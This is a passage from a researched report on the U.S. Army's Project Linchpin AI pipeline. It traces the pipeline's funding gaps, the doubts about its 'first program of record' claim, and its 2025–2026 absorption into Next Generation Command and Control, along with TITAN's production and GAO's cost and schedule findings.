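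Linchpin still had no research budget line under its own name in later years. The Department of Defense's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2025), which lists the Army's research and development spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025 and its request for 2026, has no line named for Linchpin. It has two for TITAN, with a combined $153.4 million in fiscal 2025 and a request for $47.4 million in 2026. The next year's list, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), has no Linchpin line either, although its request for fiscal 2027 adds $306 million for "C2 Data" and $488 million for "C2 Applications" (C2 is command and control).

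The lists do include a category for software pilot programs, which lets an office pay for development, purchases and maintenance from one account. This would have suited a pipeline that has to keep retraining models, but the Army's only entry in that category, from fiscal 2024 through the 2027 request, is for defensive cyber tools.

Linchpin may have had a budget even though no line was named for it, because each line can pay for several projects and the lists give only its title and total. Its money could have stayed in TITAN's lines, moved to another intelligence line, or come from accounts outside research and development. AI Accelerator Institute's *Bharat Patel*, a later biography, credits Patel with helping to establish budgets for the project. However, Christ wrote in December 2024 that other offices would be able to use Linchpin "once funded in fiscal year (FY) 2026", the year Anderson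 had given for formal status. Linchpin probably relied on TITAN's money, small-business awards and help from partners through 2024, without regular funding of its own. If so, it did not yet have the financial security that the term "program of record" implies.

### What "first" could mean

Even if Linchpin had met the definition, it would not have been the first program of record to use AI. TITAN was designed around machine learning and had its own budget lines. Its formal status was complicated because the Army developed it through a faster route for prototypes before planning a conventional program for production. But it was closer to being a program of record than Linchpin, which was relying on TITAN's budget.

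The narrower claim that Linchpin could have been the Army's first program of record for an AI pipeline is more reasonable, because TITAN's product is a ground station that uses AI. The Army might have settled the matter by listing its AI programs, but it did not answer DefenseScoop's repeated requests in 2023 to say how many it had.

Even the narrower claim was doubtful for the Defense Department as a whole. Bono and Patel had described Linchpin as the first such program for the department as well as the Army, but Maven was due to become a program of record by October 2023, before Linchpin had entered its planning phase.

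The label probably helped the project, because companies are more willing to spend money on a customer they expect to have a lasting budget, and officials outside PM IS&A may be more willing to lend staff. The label could also mislead a small company into thinking the Army had already committed to buying its product, when the Army had mostly an intention and a series of research awards.

### Work completed by the end of 2024

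The best evidence of practical work is the million or more labels that the 2024 briefing credited to the partnership with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Glidewell later wrote of support for preparing "millions of samples". One image can have many labels, and at 50 labels per image, a million labels would cover 20,000 images. Neither account gives the number of images or the sensors they came from.

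The same partnership was less advanced in other areas. Testing services and data management tools were "in progress", while the briefing marked cloud storage and computing power as "highly desired!" The software for building models was still to be determined. Linchpin also drew staff from several other Army organizations, including the Army Research Laboratory and the Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. Sharing resources was sensible for a project with little money, but it left much of the pipeline dependent on other offices' priorities.

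Glidewell reported that PM IS&A had set up initial environments for training and developing AI within six months, with help from the Army Research Laboratory and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. PM IS&A had also developed a concept for replacing models and parts of the pipeline. Glidewell named no model already in use, although he had good reason to mention one in an article celebrating the team's award.

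There is little evidence about the pilots. According to the 2024 briefing, Linchpin was "actively piloting" with unnamed operational units and programs. Glidewell wrote some months later that the team had begun collecting data and preparing for "advanced pilots". Both accounts may be right if the early pilots were small trials. No results from either kind of pilot have been found, so it is unclear whether soldiers found the models accurate or useful.

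A lack of data was holding the team back, as one planned use shows. Besides TITAN, Patel wanted to work with a new infrared sensor that could help tank crews spot things the human eye would miss. The Army owned the images, and the sensor's program office was eager to provide them along with its own algorithms. But Patel told AFCEA in April 2024 that the sensor "has not seen enough objects" for his team to apply AI to its images. He hoped to take it to military exercises to collect more images.

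## Reorganization and the move into Next Generation Command and Control, 2025 to 2026

At the start of 2025, Linchpin had a draft requirements document and its first environments for building models, but no known budget line of its own. By autumn the Army was preparing to fold it into Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a far larger effort to give commanders one shared system for data, software and communications. Several officials who had run Linchpin changed jobs in the same period.

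### What NGC2 is

The Army's older command systems each served a single function, such as artillery, logistics or airspace management, and soldiers could not easily move data between them. NGC2 replaces them with applications that all draw on the same data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). For example, a logistics officer planning a fuel delivery could see enemy positions that an intelligence unit had just reported.

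*Army Modernization* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, describes four layers of Next Generation Command and Control. The transport layer consists of the radios and satellite links that carry data. The infrastructure layer contains the computers and cloud services that store and process it. The data layer gives applications a common source of information, and the application layer holds the tools soldiers see on their screens.

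The Army expects the data layer to supply AI services too, so NGC2 needs a way to manage models. If each application company trained, tested and retrained its own, the Army would again be paying for the duplicate pipelines that Patel had called unaffordable. But when a shared tank detector drifts, its errors can appear in every application that uses its results, so somebody has to monitor it for all of them.

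### Changes of leadership

Kitz was the first to leave. The tactical communications office he had joined in 2023 became the Program Executive Office for Command, Control, Communications, and Network (PEO C3N) on 9 October 2024, with Kitz in charge and Brigadier General Kevin Chaney as deputy (Bailey, 2024, *PEO C3T officially changes name to PEO C3N*). This office would buy NGC2.

Anderson followed on 30 January 2025, leaving PM IS&A to become C3N's project manager for NGC2. Glidewell (2025), in *PM IS&A welcomes new project manager*, reported that Greg Hartman, Anderson's deputy for three years, took over PM IS&A, including Linchpin. Two of the officials who had set up Linchpin had therefore joined the NGC2 office before anyone announced that the project would move there.

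With Barker due to retire on 24 July 2025, Chaney moved from acting head of C3N to head of PEO IEW&S, and Brigadier General Shane Taylor replaced him at C3N, according to Pomerleau in *Army swapping leadership at Aberdeen program executive offices*. Chaney thus took charge of Linchpin just after running the office that would absorb it. He knew both offices, but no public evidence shows that he arranged the merger.

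Patel has left the government and is now managing director for AI missions at Accenture Federal Services, a contractor, according to his biography at the Potomac Officers Club. No announcement of the move has come to light, so its date is unknown, but he was still Linchpin's product lead at the May 2024 briefing.

### From Project Linchpin to "AI and ML tools"

Linchpin was still operating under its own name in early September 2025. With PEO IEW&S, it helped run a prize competition for tools that prepare data for AI, including software to check data automatically. The Army announced six winners on 5 September (Hepburn, 2025, *Army selects six winners in xTech AI Grand Challenge competition*).

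A few weeks later C3N reorganized itself to match the layers of NGC2. It set up separate project managers for applications, infrastructure and transport, and put Anderson in charge of a fourth office, for data and AI. In mid-October, Chaney said that Linchpin would "probably get rebranded" as "AI and ML [machine learning] tools". He added, "I don't see the Army walking away from that capability." *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) described the change as a new name and consolidation under the Army's next-generation network.

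Chaney said only "probably," and no later Army document has turned up that uses "AI and ML tools" as the project's official name. In November, *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (European Security & Defence, 2025) still described it as a PEO IEW&S project. In the same article, Sek Chai of Latent AI, one of Linchpin's contractors, predicted that the project would be a high priority if the administration cut budgets. He may have been right that the work would be a priority, but the project was already losing its separate identity.

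Patel's biography has the clearest description of what followed. It calls Linchpin "an investment activity" that provides AI operations and services under NGC2, and credits it with a network of more than 35 companies in 10 states. The biography does not define "investment activity", but the term suggests that the Army pays for Linchpin as part of NGC2, without the separate requirements and budget that Anderson had tried to secure.

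No public Army document names the office that now holds Linchpin. Anderson's data and AI office is the most likely one. *Major reorganization for PEO C3N supports Army approach* (Weaver-Folami, 2025) gives the office's mission as delivering a data platform that uses AI and keeps working when communications are poor or cut off, and Anderson had supervised Linchpin for more than two years. But the mission statement does not mention labeling data or training models, two of Linchpin's main tasks, so some of that work may have moved to another office or stayed at PM IS&A.

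The Army merged about half of the budget lines in its command and control portfolio in its fiscal 2027 request, according to Defense Daily's *Army Details Request For Budget Line Consolidation In FY ‘27*. Managers can move money more easily within a few large lines, but outsiders will find it harder to see how much a small activity such as Linchpin receives.

It is also uncertain whether joining NGC2 brought Linchpin closer to being part of a program of record. In mid-2025, DefenseScoop's *Army plans to spend roughly $3B on next-gen command and control* referred to an official NGC2 program of record, whose office the Army had set up that April. In 2026, Breaking Defense's *Army wants to field all 11 divisions NGC2 capabilities in five-year window* stated that NGC2 "is not a program of record" but a mix of capabilities. Either way, NGC2 had billions of dollars and the backing of the Army's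 chief of staff, which probably mattered more to Linchpin than program-of-record status, since it had depended on TITAN's budget. The risk is that Linchpin's work must now compete with radios and computers for the same managers' attention.

### The sensor office after the November 2025 reform

The Army was reorganizing its whole system of buying offices at the same time. On 7 November 2025 it announced that six portfolio acquisition executives would each oversee requirements, research, contracting, testing and maintenance for a broad area. The existing PEOs would become capability program executives under them, according to *The Army's 2025 Acquisition Reforms Revolutionize Processes To Expedite Cutting-Edge Capabilities* (Marino, 2026).

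Marino's list divides the programs of PEO IEW&S between two of the six portfolios. Joe Welch, the portfolio acquisition executive for command and control and counter-command and control, leads one of them, which also includes C3N. Linchpin's old office and its probable new one therefore both report to him for much of their work. One executive now has authority over both the requirements and the purchase, which might have helped Linchpin in 2023, when Anderson was trying to buy a pipeline without an approved requirements document.

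By June 2026 PEO IEW&S had become Capability Program Executive Intelligence and Spectrum Warfare (CPE ISW). It had more than 80 programs, compared with over 100 in 2020, although the Army may have counted them differently. Chaney handed the office over on 9 June to Chris Manning, who had been Welch's deputy, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *CPE ISW Leadership Changes Hands After Pivotal Year of Reorganizations*. The article, written by the office's public affairs staff, does not include Linchpin in its lists of Chaney's main achievements and the kinds of technology the office buys.

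TITAN, the ground station Linchpin was supposed to serve first, stayed with CPE ISW. On 1 September 2026 the Army announced $192 million in production orders for eight stations over the next 18 months. Palantir received $127 million and Anduril, which builds the vehicle-mounted hardware, received $65 million, according to *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award* (Lawrence, 2026). The Army had already received 10 prototypes.

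The station now works with NGC2. At Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise in the Mojave Desert that ended in July 2026, TITAN stations across the training area shared targets through the NGC2 prototype's data mesh, which Anduril developed. Officials told Lawrence that TITAN's AI combined imagery with intercepted signals to locate targets more accurately. Major Dell Barnes, a product manager, described a human "on the loop", which usually means the system can act within set limits unless a person intervenes. But Barnes also said an analyst would always approve a target before it went to the artillery, which is closer to the human "in the loop" that Anderson promised in 2023.

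It is unclear whether any of TITAN's models came from Linchpin. A summary of TITAN's budget by HigherGov, a commercial database of government spending, lists funding for a secure environment to deliver models to the system. The Army would take algorithms from across the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies and tune them for its own use, with help from "Project Linchpin and other government sources".

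That description supports the view that Linchpin contributed something, and the money may be Linchpin's own, since the fiscal 2024 budget funded Linchpin through TITAN. But the description only states what the money is for. No public source identifies a Linchpin model running on a TITAN, and the models in use could equally have come from Palantir or Maven. If TITAN's environment is separate from the one NGC2 is building, the Army is now paying for two pipelines in the same portfolio.

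### How NGC2 adds and tunes models

NGC2's plans for AI sound much like Linchpin's. In December 2025 Welch said that when the Army identified "specific model gaps", NGC2 would have "a pipeline to very rapidly move that through". Anderson told companies that the Army could offer them its data and access to soldiers, according to *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025). Patel and Bono had offered small companies much the same thing in 2023.

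In August 2026 the Army disclosed that Striveworks, a company in Austin, Texas, was building NGC2's basic AI layer. Welch said the layer would provide a model registry (a catalog of models and their versions), validation, deployment and monitoring, according to Breaking Defense's *Striveworks to build AI layer for NGC2 at corps level, Army says* (2026). If the registry also records the data used to develop each version, it could provide the traceability that was a goal of Linchpin. Units would be able to use models that other units had developed, which was also part of Patel's argument for sharing.

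Those four functions cover the second half of Linchpin's loop. Welch's list does not include collecting data, labeling it or training models, even though these steps held Linchpin back in 2024. NGC2's shared data should make collection easier, but people or software will still have to label it.

Under Linchpin's plan, staff would retrain the models centrally and send out new versions. But Welch wants soldiers as well as developers to be able to fine-tune models in the field by training them a little further on local examples. During exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, the 4th Infantry Division had already trained models to go through sensor data and propose targets for the commander to approve.

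Bradley Boyd worried that military networks were too weak to deliver new models quickly. Local tuning could solve part of that problem, because a unit that meets a new kind of camouflage could adapt its own model without waiting for an update. The unit would still need labeled examples and enough computing power. Anderson said storage and computing were almost unlimited at the highest headquarters, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story."

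Testing would also become harder. In a hypothetical case where each of 11 divisions tuned one shared model twice a month, the Army would have 264 new versions a year to check. If it skipped some tests, a division might correct its model for local camouflage without noticing that the model had become worse at finding uncovered tanks. Any other unit that took that model from the registry would have the same problem.

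NGC2 also gives a single company more of the AI work than Linchpin's founders intended. Anderson had wanted separate contracts so that one company could test another's model. Striveworks is responsible for validation, deployment and monitoring, and Breaking Defense also refers to the firm's own models. If Striveworks validates those, the Army will need someone else to check the results. The Army Test and Evaluation Command, which has assessed several NGC2 exercises, could do this, but its published role is to assess the system as a whole.

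Competition is stronger among application developers. More than 60 companies were contributing to NGC2 by July 2026, and Welch said those whose products kept delivering value would do well. In October the Army awarded nine companies a total of $93.6 million to build applications, according to *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026). That was far more than Linchpin's first research awards.

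NGC2's security checks cover some of what Linchpin meant by "trusted AI". Axios reported that in a recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while staff investigated. Such monitoring helps against compromised software but, like code scans, could miss a trojan in an AI model.

### GAO's findings on schedule and cost

GAO published its review on 20 August 2026, three weeks after Army leaders had declared NGC2 ready to expand. The Army hoped to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but it had no schedule beyond fiscal 2027 showing which units would receive the system each year, and no estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost.

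The missing schedule matters for the AI work because developers need data from the places where units will fight. I Corps, which oversees Army units in the Pacific, is next in line for NGC2. Models that the 4th Infantry Division tuned in Colorado may do badly in the Pacific, as Patel had warned about models built for Europe. The 25th Infantry Division, based in Hawaii, has also been testing NGC2 software and could supply more suitable data. For units due to receive NGC2 after 2027, nobody outside the Army can tell which data its staff should be collecting now.

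GAO counted about $3.3 billion in NGC2 funding requests for fiscal 2026. More than half was for transport, and $140 million, or about 4%, was for the data layer. GAO did not say how much of the data layer money was for AI. A lifetime cost estimate for NGC2 would have to include both the high purchase price of radios and the continuing cost of AI models, which Anderson had found hard to predict in 2023.

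The AI work may get a cost estimate sooner than the rest of NGC2. The Army is buying the data layer through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which normally requires a cost estimate before the execution phase. NGC2 entered the planning phase in September 2024, ten months after Linchpin did, and the Army expected to finish that phase by the end of September 2026. GAO found the larger gap in the parts of NGC2 that the Army was buying by other routes. It recommended a unit-by-unit schedule and a preliminary cost estimate for the whole effort, to accompany the fiscal 2028 budget request, and the Defense Department agreed to both.
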